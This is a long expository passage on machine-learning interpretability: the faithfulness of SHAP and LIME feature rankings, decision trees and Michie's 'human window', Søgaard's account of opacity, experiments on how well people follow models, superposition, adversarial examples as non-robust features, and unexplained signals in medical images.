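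An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes. The usual test is to remove the features it ranks highest and see how much the output changes. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, did this for six models that use 47 features to predict whether a shipment of medical supplies will go by air or by truck or ship. Replacing the top five features on the SHAP list with their average values changed 22.5% of the predictions, compared with 17.8% for the top five on the LIME list and 5.2% for five random features.

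So the lists carry real information, although comparison with random features is an easy test here because most of the 47 features barely matter. More than three-quarters of the predictions also stayed the same when their five "most important" features were removed. About 76% of the shipments went by air, so many of these predictions probably would not have changed whichever few features were removed, but the result is still a problem for anyone who presents those five as the reason for a prediction.

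In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) changed one feature at a time to test whether the top feature on a list moved the prediction more than the bottom one. Their models predicted numbers (house prices and wine quality) rather than categories. For houses, the top feature failed this test in only 6% of cases. For wine, which has eleven correlated chemical measurements, it failed in 20% of cases with LIME and 26% with SHAP.

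The scores on the lists were less reliable than the order. The ratio between the top two features' scores misstated their relative effects in 33% to 70% of cases, depending on the method and the data, so a feature that scores twice as high as another doesn't necessarily have about twice the effect. Between 26% and 33% of the features rated as nearly irrelevant still changed the prediction or the explanation noticeably. Spieker and colleagues point out that the method isn't necessarily at fault, since a feature with little effect on average can matter in combination with others. This is still a problem for short lists, because they leave these features out.

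The two studies also give different explanations for why similar models get different lists. Balfaqih and Arief found that two models typically shared about three of their top five features, and they attribute the disagreement to real differences between the models. Spieker and colleagues suspect that such differences often come from the explanation method. When two of their models had different top features, they checked whether each model was more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model was. In 66% to 76% of the cases they could test, this was not true. Their check addresses the question more directly, since a list can beat random deletion and still have the wrong feature at the top. But few of their pairs disagreed, so the evidence is limited.

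Researchers measure faithfulness in several ways, and the measures can disagree about which explanation is best. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two of them. Comprehensiveness is how far the output drops when the top features are removed, and sufficiency is how far it drops when only the top features remain. Suppose a filter gives an email 0.6 if it contains "prize" or "winner" or both, and another 0.4 if it contains "click". An email with all three words scores 1.0. If the explanation may name only one word, "click" is better than "prize" on comprehensiveness, because removing "click" lowers the score by 0.4, while removing "prize" changes nothing as long as "winner" remains. But "prize" is better on sufficiency, because the email scores 0.6 with only "prize" and 0.4 with only "click".

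Removing "prize" changes nothing, because "winner" is still there, while removing "click" lowers the score by 0.4, so "click" is the better explanation by comprehensiveness. But an email with only "prize" scores 0.6 and one with only "click" scores 0.4, so "prize" is better by sufficiency. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) studies such reversals and regards them as a practical problem for developers and auditors. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the ranking of explanation methods is also highly sensitive to what replaces a deleted feature. Balfaqih and Arief tried both averages and random values from the data as replacements, and in their case the result held up.

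Deletion tests also can't settle the dispute about suppressors. Removing age from the blood pressure model would make its predictions worse, so a list with age near the top passes the test. A doctor reading that list could still wrongly conclude that age is linked to the disease.

Correlated features cause a further difficulty that better methods can't remove. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A stable ranking stays the same when someone retrains the model with different random numbers, and a complete ranking always puts one of any two features above the other.

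Two features can be so alike that one training run produces a model that relies more on the first, and another run produces a model that relies more on the second. A faithful ranking then has to put the first feature on top for one model and the second on top for the other. A stable ranking has to be the same for both models, so it can't be faithful to both unless it ranks the features as tied, which makes it incomplete. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

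One example is a credit model whose features include income and debt-to-income ratio. Across 20 training runs, SHAP may rank income first about half the time and the debt ratio first the other half. A lender can avoid this instability by averaging the rankings from 25 or more models and reporting a tie. But if the lender uses only one of those models to make decisions, a rejected applicant who asks why may be better served by that model's own ranking, even though it is unstable, because the average reflects models that weren't used to assess the application.

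## When learned rules are too many to follow

A ranked list of features is a summary, so it leaves something out. A lender who wants to avoid summaries could use a decision tree, which consists of plain questions about features that people understand. Anyone can follow a branch to the category at its end, but in the early 1980s, researchers found that a tree could be fast and accurate and still make no sense to the people best qualified to read it.

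### How a learner grows a tree

Many decision-tree learners descend from ID3, a program by the computer scientist Ross Quinlan. His paper *Induction of Decision Trees* (1986) demonstrates it on 14 Saturday mornings, 9 of them suitable for an unnamed activity and 5 unsuitable. The features are outlook (sunny, overcast or rain), temperature, humidity and whether it is windy.

ID3 chooses its first question by measuring how mixed the labels are before and after each possible question. For a group of p suitable and n unsuitable mornings, the measure is

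I(p, n) = −(p/(p+n)) log₂(p/(p+n)) − (n/(p+n)) log₂(n/(p+n))

The entropy of a group of mornings is 1 bit when the group is evenly split between the two labels and 0 when every morning has the same label. For all 14 mornings it is 0.940. A question about the outlook divides them into five sunny mornings (two suitable), four overcast ones (all suitable) and five rainy ones (three suitable). The sunny and rainy groups have 0.971 bits each and the overcast group has 0, so the average, weighted by group size, is 0.694. Asking about the outlook therefore reduces the entropy by about 0.25 bits. Humidity reduces it by 0.15, wind by 0.05 and temperature by 0.03, so the outlook goes at the top of the tree.

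The learner then repeats the calculation inside each group. The overcast mornings need no further question. Humidity separates the sunny mornings perfectly, and wind does the same for the rainy ones. The finished tree has three questions and five answers, few enough for most people to memorize in a minute. It classifies all 14 mornings correctly without using the temperature.

Quinlan preferred simple trees because he thought they were more likely to be right about new cases, not because they were easier to follow. His algorithm, ID3, chooses the question that gains the most information at each step, which it calculates using only counts of labels. It will therefore build a tree with a hundred questions if the problem needs them.

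### Chess rules that a chess master could not follow

Quinlan first used this approach on a problem that the AI researcher Donald Michie had set a class at Stanford in 1978 (Michie, 1985, in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*). The problem comes from a chess ending in which one side has a king and rook and the other a king and knight. In the harder version, the program has to decide whether the side with the rook can make a move that lets it capture the knight or give checkmate whatever the reply. Chess masters can take half a minute over such a position and occasionally get it wrong.

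Quinlan spent months writing the best program he could by hand. He also defined 49 features of a position and gave ID3 715 labelled examples. ID3 produced a tree with 177 nodes (questions and answers together) in 34 seconds. The tree was as accurate as his own program and ran five times faster.

A chess master who looked at the tree could not understand any of it. Michie calls the result "just a total blackout". This is an anecdote about one reader, not an experiment, though Michie adds that his laboratory in Edinburgh repeatedly saw the same thing with other chess material, and that industrial partners saw it in programs for finding faults in circuit boards. The case is still very useful because it rules out many other causes of opacity. The tree was not secret, it had no weights, and a person had defined every feature in it.

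Learned rules aren't always this hard to follow. Michie also describes a project in Illinois that learned rules for 19 soybean diseases from 307 cases. The rules misdiagnosed only one of 376 new plants. Barry Jacobsen, a plant pathologist, had written his own rules, which were right 83% of the time, and with a lot of work he raised that to 93%. He then gave up and adopted the learned rules as his reference material, so he presumably found them readable.

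Michie called the zone in which people can follow a program the "human window". *The Creative Computer* (1984), his book with Rory Johnston, places it between two extremes. One is a table that Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories computed for the ending of king and queen against king and rook, with a move for each of about four million positions. In 1977 Thompson invited two strong players, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, to play the queen's side against it. Every position was a theoretical win for them, but they repeatedly failed to win. Thompson's program kept separating its king and rook, which players learn never to do in this ending, and the only explanation available for a move was that it was in the table.

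A program at the other extreme searches ahead through possible moves. It can print its whole analysis, but that may include a hundred million positions, too many for anyone to take in. Inside the window, a person can manage both the amount to remember and the amount to calculate.

A tree with 177 nodes is tiny compared with either extreme, so its size can't be the whole explanation. An experiment in Michie's circle helps show what else matters. Shapiro (1983), in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, studied a chess ending in which White has a king and a pawn one step from promotion, and Black has a king and rook. The task is to say which of the 209,718 legal positions with White to move are wins for White. Shapiro wanted a "brain-compatible" rule, one that a person could both understand and check in their head on any position.

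With the help of chess experts, Shapiro divided the problem into nine smaller ones, such as whether Black can profit from the white king being in check. ID3 then grew a small tree for each, and some trees used the answers of others as features. For comparison, he gave ID3 all 36 basic features at once and grew 50 single trees. Both the nine-part rule and the single trees gave the right answer for every legal position, but he found only the nine-part rule understandable.

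The single trees had 95.6 nodes on average. The nine small trees were no smaller in total, since eight of them already add up to 97 nodes. But the largest of those eight has only 15, and each one reads like a checklist, in which a question either settles the matter or leads to the next one. Each tree also deals with something chess players already think about. Shapiro relied on his own and his experts' judgement and didn't measure anyone's understanding, but the comparison is a good reason to doubt that counting nodes is enough to tell how understandable a rule is. The nine-part rule also took about ten weeks of work, and the single trees needed about 15% less computation to run.

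### From one tree to several hundred

Developers often combine many trees, usually because the combination makes fewer mistakes. In a random forest, the learner grows each tree from a different random sample of the examples and considers only a random selection of features for each question. The trees then vote. In a boosted model, the learner grows the trees one after another, training each new tree to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. If the right output for a spam email is 1 and the first tree gives 0.6, the second tree trains on the missing 0.4. If it supplies 0.3, the third trains on the remaining 0.1.

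This makes the later trees hard to interpret. One branch of the 300th tree might end by adding 0.002 to the total of the other trees, and a reader can follow every question leading to it and still learn almost nothing about spam.

A tree with ten levels of yes-or-no questions has up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves (the ends of its branches), so 500 full trees have 512,000. Someone who spent ten seconds on each leaf would need about 178 eight-hour days to read them all, and would probably forget the first tree long before reaching the last. Classifying a single email requires only ten questions per tree, but that is still 5,000 questions, more than most people would answer by hand.

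Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person, given an input and the model's parameters, can work through every calculation that leads to the output in a reasonable time. He points out that this could refer to the size of the whole model or to the work needed for one prediction, which can differ greatly in a tree. An applicant can learn why a tree rejected her from ten questions and answers, but an auditor checking whether the same tree ever does anything terrible may need to read all 1,024 leaves. Lipton concludes that no type of model is inherently interpretable, and that a deep tree or a long list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. The hand-designed network with two hidden units for "exactly one of these words" is easier to follow than Quinlan's chess tree.

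A rule that is merely long may still differ from one that a reader can't inspect at all. In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli calls a model fathomable if a person can contemplate all of it at once, and intelligible if an expert can inspect it, though perhaps not all at once. He counts long rule lists, random forests and boosted trees as intelligible but not fathomable, and deep networks as neither. A deep network's calculations are explicit, but so many inputs affect one another that nobody can say in practice how they lead to the output.

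Zerilli is right that inspecting a model in pieces can be very useful. Someone who has read one branch of a decision tree knows how the tree classifies every email that reaches the end of that branch, however large the rest of the tree is. But in a forest of 500 trees, the other 499 can outvote that one. Zerilli's criterion is also hard to apply. He says a model stays intelligible as long as it is linear, but forests aren't linear. He also puts support vector machines in the same class as deep networks, although Burrell's spam filter was a support vector machine with one readable weight for each word.

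### Søgaard's test

Anders Søgaard, who distinguished prediction opacity from training opacity, has tried to find out which properties of neural networks cause each. He takes a small model that people can understand, adds one property, and checks whether the result is opaque. Removing a property from an opaque network wouldn't tell him much, because its other properties could still make it opaque.

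He starts with small decision trees and naive Bayes classifiers. A naive Bayes spam filter counts how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, and combines the resulting probabilities as if the words occurred independently. He examines five properties.

| Property | What it means | Enough for prediction opacity? | Enough for training opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | very many parameters | yes | no |
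| Continuity | calculation with continuous quantities, not just yes or no | no | no |
| Nonlinearity | the output is not a plain weighted sum | no | no |
| Instrumentality | parameters without a set meaning | no | no |
| Incrementality | training on a few examples at a time, in some order | no | yes, if the order affects the result |

Søgaard illustrates opacity caused by size with an imagined naive Bayes classifier of film reviews. It might call a 50-word review positive because four positive words outweigh two negative ones, and a 100-word review positive because eight outweigh four. As the reviews get longer, the explanation eventually includes more words than anyone can keep in mind. The training is still not opaque, because each parameter comes from a simple count that anyone can repeat. Søgaard adds that shrinking a large model may not help much, since removing 19 of every 20 parameters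 from a network with a million still leaves 50,000.

Continuity alone doesn't make a classifier hard to interpret, because people understand small naive Bayes classifiers, which use continuous probabilities. Nonlinearity alone doesn't either, because people understand small decision trees, which are nonlinear. The most common nonlinear functions in neural networks are also simple. They have the same shape as an income tax that takes nothing up to a threshold and a fixed share of everything above it. Søgaard gives an example that combines two such steps. The first replaces x with 3x + 4 if x is above 30, and the second multiplies the result by 4 and adds 3 if that result is above 15. A reader has to remember only three cases: numbers up to 15 stay the same, those above 15 and up to 30 become 4x + 3, and larger ones become 12x + 19.

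When people say that hidden units have no meaning, they often have instrumentality in mind. Søgaard replies that scientists invent intermediate quantities all the time. Mass is the product of volume and density, and a decision tree with a question about mass is no harder to read than one with questions about volume and density. But mass is a convenient example because physicists already have a name for it and know what it is useful for. A hidden unit may combine its inputs in a way that no existing word describes.

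The order of training examples can change what a perceptron learns. Suppose it trains on two spam emails, one containing only the word "click" and the other only "dollar". If the "click" email comes first, the perceptron gives "click" a weight of 1 and raises the bias to 1. It then needs no correction for the other email, so "dollar" keeps a weight of 0. If the emails come in the opposite order, the weights are reversed. Søgaard notes that some learners take examples one at a time but are guaranteed to produce the same tree in any order, so they don't cause this problem.

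He concludes that large size is enough to make a model's predictions opaque, and that order-dependent training is enough to make its training opaque. His bold hypothesis is that no small model's predictions are opaque.

The number of parameters can overstate how hard a classifier is to follow. For example, a network with three words as features, 1,000 hidden units and no activation function has 5,001 weights and biases, but multiplying them through reduces it to three weights and one bias that always give the same answers. The size that matters is therefore that of the shortest version a person can use. Søgaard's argument partly allows for this, since he says that some problems have no short solution.

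Small rules can also be harder to understand than he suggests. One such rule starts with a number between 0 and 1, applies the formula 4x(1 − x), from population biology, ten times in a row, and gives "yes" if the result is above 0.6. As the starting number goes from 0 to 1, the answer switches 1,024 times, so a decision tree that copied the rule exactly would need 1,025 leaves. Mathematicians know a substitution that makes the pattern easier to describe, so they might not call the rule opaque. But most people could check any single case with a calculator and still be unable to explain the answer except by repeating the arithmetic.

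One objection to this test is that networks have all these properties at once, and the combination may make them hard to interpret. Søgaard answers that many networks lack one or two of the properties, and that some random forests are instrumental and incremental but still easy to understand when they are small. That answer covers those two properties, but not the combination of size and nonlinearity. Each hidden unit that replaces negative results with 0 is simple, but 25 of them can be on or off in as many as 33,554,432 combinations, and the network applies a different weighted sum to the features in each one. Without the activation function, all 25 would collapse into a single weighted sum. So nonlinearity may not make a small model opaque, but it is often why a large one cannot be described briefly.

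Training opacity also depends on size. Søgaard says that even a network with two parameters has it, because thousands or millions of examples may have adjusted each one, in an order that nobody recorded. But developers can record the order, and he accepts that the history is then accessible. The remaining obstacle is the length of the record.

### How much people can follow

None of these arguments establishes how large a model can be before people lose track. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a linear model, which predicts a number instead of a category. The model used two features (bathrooms and floor area) for some participants and eight for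 others. Within each group, some participants saw the model's weights and others saw only its prediction. The researchers chose the apartments and rounded the prices so that both models gave the same prediction in almost every case and the groups differed only in what they saw of the model.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then saw twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. A comparison group had no model. Those who saw the two-feature model with its weights were clearly the best at guessing its predictions. Those who saw all eight weights did worst, even compared with people who saw no weights. The researchers hadn't planned this last comparison, but the same pattern appeared in a second experiment with 750 new people and prices scaled down to typical American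 levels.

Eight weights are far fewer than 177 nodes or 512,000 leaves. The participants were members of the public who were paid $2.50 and did the sums in their heads, so an engineer with a spreadsheet would do better. But the people who get letters about their loan applications are also members of the public.

Being able to predict the model was less useful than one might expect. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the simple model with its weights followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, although participants would have done better on average by following the model. The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which both models priced far too high because they added $350,000 per bathroom. The people who could see that weight were in the best position to notice the problem, but they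 corrected the price less than those who couldn't.

The most likely explanation is that the weights took up people's attention. In the fourth experiment, the researchers showed some people a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and the difference between the groups almost disappeared. In the third, people gave their own estimates before they saw any model. Those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than similar groups had in the first two experiments, so the order in which people see information can matter as much as the amount.

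Shorter explanations may not help people judge a model's accuracy. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020), participants used explanations to decide which model was more accurate. The number of features had no detectable effect on how well they did (estimated effect 0.02, 95% interval −0.03 to 0.06). Having only two features had helped people work out what a model would predict, but this task was to compare models.

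## Internal features that have no human names

The people in the apartment experiments struggled with eight weights, but they knew that each one belonged to a familiar feature, such as the number of bathrooms. Most weights in a deep network belong to internal features, which are quantities the network computes in its hidden layers without anyone having specified them. Some of these features match things people have words for, but others don't, or do so only when a researcher looks at many units together.

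### How hidden layers build new quantities

An image classifier starts with pixels, which individually mean very little. Suppose a hidden unit has a weight of 1 for each of three pixels in a column and −1 for each of the three pixels to their right. On an evenly lit wall, the six weighted values add up to 0. Where a bright area meets a dark one, the total is large, so the unit detects a vertical edge. A convolutional network, a common type for images, applies the same small set of weights at every position to produce a map of the edges. A unit in the next layer can combine the maps for vertical and horizontal edges to detect corners, and later layers can build larger shapes from those.

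People have names for edges and corners, but training doesn't favour features because they have names. In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026) contrasts this with psychiatry, where a psychiatrist typically helps to choose brain-scan features before training starts. One such feature is cortical thickness, which anyone in the field can define and measure. The features that a network builds for itself may have no clear meaning to a psychiatrist.

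Sometimes a network seems to arrive at a quantity that scientists already use. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, discusses two examples from particle physics. When a heavy particle decays into two lighter ones, a detector can measure the energy E and momentum p of each, and physicists then work out the mass of the original particle from

m² = (E₁ + E₂)² − |p₁ + p₂|²

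in units where the speed of light is 1. Pierre Baldi and colleagues trained several classifiers on simulated collisions to pick out those that had produced a hypothetical heavy particle. The simpler classifiers did much better when the physicists supplied masses like this one along with the basic measurements. A deep network improved only a little, presumably because it was already extracting most of that information from the basic measurements.

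Spencer Chang and colleagues tested this idea more directly, with a different hypothetical particle. They reweighted the simulated collisions so that the mass no longer helped distinguish the two categories, and the network then did no better than guessing. In a second version of the theory, they also had to remove a quantity related to the angles at which particles flew out. This is good evidence that the network depended on information about the mass, but it doesn't show that any one unit in the network computes the mass.

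### Why units and concepts don't match up

Hidden units can mix words much as principal component analysis does. If one unit holds the sum of "money" and "please" and another holds their difference, the next layer can still recover either word, but each unit responds to both words. Ratti describes this coding as distributed, because many units help represent each feature and each unit helps represent many features.

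That example had enough units for each word to have its own. A network can also store more features than it has units, if some errors are acceptable. Researchers call this superposition. The smallest interesting case has three features and two units. Suppose the features are whether an email is about money, music or cooking. Each topic gets an arrow of length 1 in a plane, with 120 degrees between any two arrows. The two units hold the arrow's coordinates.

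| Topic | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| money | 1 | 0 |
| music | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| cooking | −0.5 | −0.87 |

An email about several topics gets the sum of their arrows. To read off a topic, the next layer multiplies the value of each unit by the matching coordinate of that topic's arrow and adds the results. An arrow read against itself gives 1. Read against either of the others it gives −0.5, which is the cosine of 120 degrees. The reading for money is therefore

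money − 0.5 × music − 0.5 × cooking

so it picks up interference from both of the other topics. An activation function that replaces negative results with 0 can remove much of this.

| Topics in the email | Readings (money, music, cooking) | After replacing negatives with 0 |
|---|---|---|
| money | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| money and music | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| all three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

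When an email is about one topic, the network identifies it perfectly. When it is about two, the network identifies both, but at half strength. When it is about all three, their arrows cancel out, and the email looks the same as one about none of them.

How much this matters depends on how often the topics occur together. If each topic turns up in 5% of emails, independently of the others, about 14% of emails contain at least one of them and only 0.7% contain more than one. The network can then store an extra feature while making very few errors. If each topic turns up in half of all emails, half of all emails contain two or more, and the arrangement works badly.

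Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, found that training produces such arrangements without anyone designing them. They trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were nearly always present, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was rare, they stored all five, with the arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring arrows in a pentagon interfere by +0.31. The activation function removes only negative values, so a bias of −0.31 is needed to cancel this interference. The bias also lowers the correct reading from 1 to 0.69, but later weights can scale it up again.

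Larger layers can hold many more features. Two random directions in a layer of 1,000 units typically interfere by only about 0.03, so the layer can hold far more than 1,000 features as long as few are active at once.

In the three-topic example, the first unit goes up for money and down for music and cooking. Music and cooking have no hidden connection, though someone who inspected only that unit might look for one. All three features have names, and the arrows make them easy to read. Real networks are harder to interpret because nobody knows the arrows in advance, although researchers have developed methods that recover some of them.

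### Patterns that people can't see

Finding the right direction is less helpful if people can't recognise what it responds to. A pattern can predict the right answer very well and still be invisible to people, because a computer can add up thousands of tiny differences.

In a hypothetical set of dog and cat photographs, each has 10,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, and a fixed pattern assigns a plus or a minus to every pixel. In dog pictures, the plus pixels are on average 0.01 brighter than normal and the minus pixels 0.01 darker. In cat pictures, this is reversed. Each pixel also varies by about 0.2 for unrelated reasons, so nobody could see the pattern. But a unit can add up the plus pixels, subtract the minus pixels and divide by 10,000. If the pixels vary independently, this reduces the random variation to about 0.002. The result is close to 0.01 for dogs and −0.01 for cats, so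 its sign almost always identifies the animal correctly.

It is also easy to fool. Changing every pixel of a dog picture by 0.02 in the right direction gives the picture a result typical of a cat. That change is about five steps on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, so the picture would look much the same to a person. Researchers call inputs with small changes like these adversarial examples.

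Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many adversarial examples work by altering useful patterns of this sort. They label each image x with y = 1 or −1 and define a feature f as any function of the image, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above 0, and robust if the average stays above 0 even when an adversary makes the most damaging change to each image within some limit. Ordinary training takes account only of the average before any such change. In the dog and cat example, that average is about 0.98, but it falls to about −0.98 after the change, so the feature is useful but not robust.

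In one experiment, the researchers took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, and changed each image very slightly so that an ordinary trained classifier would put it in a wrong category. They then labelled the image with that wrong category. In one version, the labels followed a fixed scheme, in which dogs were labelled as cats, cats as birds, and so on. To a person, every image looks mislabelled. The researchers trained a new classifier only on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

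If the new classifier had learned only from what people can see, it would have labeled dogs as cats and been wrong nearly every time. The team's online account, also called *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, reports that the classifier was right 44% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. The classifier must have learned the faint patterns that the changes had added, and those patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs. The experiment doesn't measure how much they influence an ordinary classifier, which can also use visible features.

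In another experiment, the researchers tried to remove such patterns. They started with a classifier that was harder to fool because it had been trained on adversarial examples. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same values in the classifier's last hidden layer as the training image. A new classifier trained in the ordinary way on these adjusted images was accurate and also fairly hard to fool. When they repeated the procedure starting with an ordinary classifier, the new classifier was accurate but very easy to fool.

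Ilyas and colleagues argue that methods that make explanations clearer by favouring patterns that look sensible to people may hide features the classifier uses. If so, developers may have to change how they train the model to get an explanation that is both faithful and understandable, rather than adding one afterwards.

Later work has narrowed these conclusions. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that use predictive patterns from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for such bugs, citing Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed some. A successful attack therefore doesn't by itself show that a classifier has found a predictive pattern in the data.

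Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question whether the faint patterns should be called useful. They built sets of images containing mainly robust or mainly non-robust features and trained networks on them in four ways. One was ordinary training with labels. In the other three, the network first learned without labels by matching altered copies of an image, filling in missing patches or removing noise. They then trained a simple linear classifier on the resulting internal features. On CIFAR-10, the robust features kept at least 79% of the accuracy obtained with the original images under every method, while the non-robust features kept as little as 31%. They conclude that the non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one kind of training. They also found that training on the supposedly robust images gave only limited protection against a stronger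 attack.

That is a good reason not to treat the faint patterns as fundamental facts about dogs and cats. But a classifier trained on labelled images may still use them, so it is no easier to interpret. Training a network to fill in missing patches also does little to make it preserve a pattern that barely affects how the image looks, so its failure to pick one up isn't very surprising.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some of these non-robust features respond to small details that seem meaningless alone but belong to larger patterns people recognise. Others are artefacts of the dataset and have no connection to such patterns. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner considers whether people miss these features because their eyesight isn't sharp enough or because they can't take in fine detail spread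 over a whole image. He also asks whether people would use the features to sort things if they could see them. They presumably wouldn't want to use a feature that was an artefact of how the photographs were collected.

### Race in X-rays and sex in retinas

Similar puzzles have come up in medicine. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which radiologists aren't known to be able to do. The networks' AUC, which would be 0.5 for guessing, was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans, and 0.81 for mammograms. The networks also did well on images from hospitals that hadn't supplied the training data.

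The researchers then tested whether differences in body weight, disease or breast density could explain the predictions. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the other two reached 0.61. The researchers also filtered out coarse detail until people could no longer tell that the pictures were X-rays, and the networks could still predict race. No single part of the body or level of detail seemed to be responsible.

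*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Lotter, 2024) later offered a partial explanation. Using two large public collections, Lotter found that technical settings, including how staff take an X-ray and how software processes it, affect the predictions. These settings can differ between racial groups in a hospital's data for reasons unrelated to anatomy, such as which patients get a portable X-ray in bed. Lotter doesn't claim that this accounts for all of the networks' accuracy, but it is a reason not to assume that a signal must be mysterious because the first few explanations failed.

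The retina is a similar case. In *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2018) trained networks on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients and tested them on two other groups of 12,026 and 999 patients. The networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97, although eye doctors knew of no clear difference between men's and women's retinas. Heatmaps for sex highlighted the optic disc, the blood vessels and the macula (the central area), and to some extent the rest of the retina. These areas make up most of the photograph, and the heatmaps don't show which of their features the networks used.

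Korot and colleagues (2021) repeated the result with a different network, trained on 84,743 photographs. On 252 photographs from an eye hospital, it identified the person's sex correctly for 85% of healthy eyes but only 69% of eyes with disease at the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. This suggests that the fovea matters, though the test was small. Yamashita and colleagues (2020) looked for differences that people could measure. In 112 healthy volunteers, a combination of measurements such as the colour around the optic disc and the angles of the blood vessels separated men from women moderately well. So part of the signal may be familiar quantities that nobody had thought to compare between the sexes. However, these measurements predicted sex less accurately than the networks did, and nobody has shown that the networks use them.

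### Opaque representations and unnamed variables

The philosopher Paul Humphreys used the term "representational opacity" for the difficulty of saying what a network's internal features stand for. As Ratti explains, Humphreys thought that these features are implicit as well as distributed, so someone has to transform the stored values to find out what they refer to, and often nobody knows which transformation to use. In the three-topic example, the value for music is implicit because neither unit holds it, but anyone with the arrows can work it out. Humphreys also suggested that some internal features may refer to aspects of the world that people aren't used to and perhaps can't interpret.

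Boge makes a related claim. He distinguishes the opacity of how a network learned from the opacity of what it learned, and holds that the second has no counterpart in computer simulations. A climate simulation may have too many steps for anyone to follow, but its programmers began with concepts such as temperature and pressure and wrote equations for them. With a deep network, scientists choose what the inputs and outputs mean, and training determines everything in between. Boge also argues that the two kinds of opacity are independent. Chang and colleagues could show that their network needed information about mass without studying how its weights had changed during training.

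In that experiment, the physicists already had the concept of mass and knew what to remove. Boge worries about cases where scientists have no such concept. He calls this the "Actually Smart Hans Problem", after the horse that only seemed to count. A network has this problem if it succeeds because of features that hold up well on new data but that no person has a concept for. His example is SciNet, a network that learned to predict the position of a pendulum. The researchers gave it three internal units to summarise the motion. One came to follow the strength of the damping, another followed the spring constant, and the third was barely active. The researchers could see this only because they knew which two quantities to plot the units against, which they wouldn't know for a phenomenon that nobody understands yet.

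The obvious reply is that scientists often use quantities before they know what they mean. Boge himself discusses the Rydberg formula, which gives the wavelengths λ of the light that hydrogen emits:

1/λ = R(1/n₁² − 1/n₂²)

With n₁ = 2 and n₂ = 3, Rydberg's formula gives hydrogen's red line at about 656 nanometres. Johannes Rydberg published the formula in 1888 without knowing why whole numbers should appear in it. In 1913 Niels Bohr connected them to the energy levels of the atom, and Boge notes that the formula had strongly influenced Bohr's work. The whole numbers were therefore a useful clue before they had an accepted interpretation. Søgaard's argument that parameters without a set meaning don't make a model opaque by themselves also supports this reply.

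Rydberg's formula suggests that a missing name can be overcome. But the formula has only two whole numbers and one constant, which physicists could write down and study separately. An internal feature in a deep network may be one of thousands, with its value spread over many units that also carry other features, so researchers have to find it before they can ask what it means. Boge also thinks that networks differ from such formulas because they can develop stand-ins for concepts that nobody built in. Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, adds that scientists normally interpret a model's parts when they use it to represent something, but do not when they apply a generic deep network.

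Boge's strongest claim, that this opacity is unique to deep networks, is harder to defend. A classifier with a Gaussian kernel also relies on combinations of features that nobody chose or named. Boge (2024) says that his argument may apply to other systems that combine complex learning with very flexible models. He also accepts that the Actually Smart Hans Problem is not inevitable and that better interpretation methods may partly solve it. The retina is perhaps the nearest thing to an example so far, and even there researchers have found some ordinary differences.

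Whether a missing name matters also depends on what the classifier is for. In Ratti's example from cancer research, a biologist who wants to explain how a tumour develops needs to connect the parts of a model to genes and processes in the cell, which may be impossible with a large network. A biologist who only wants to sort tumours into types can check the results against clinical and laboratory measurements. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) similarly argues that astronomers can trust an opaque method where other methods independently check its results.

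A hospital can check an X-ray classifier this way by comparing how often it misses disease in different racial groups. If the rates differ, the hospital still has to find out why. Lotter reduced one such difference by adjusting for the technical settings, without using information about patients' race, because by then he knew which ones to adjust for.

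## How much of trained networks has been deciphered

Lotter linked the X-ray settings to the networks' predictions but did not work out how the networks compute race from an image. Other researchers try to recover the calculation itself from a network's weights and its activations, the values its units take on a given input. This field, called mechanistic interpretability, has recovered nearly all of the calculation in a few tiny networks but only fragments of it in large ones.

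### A network that adds by turning circles

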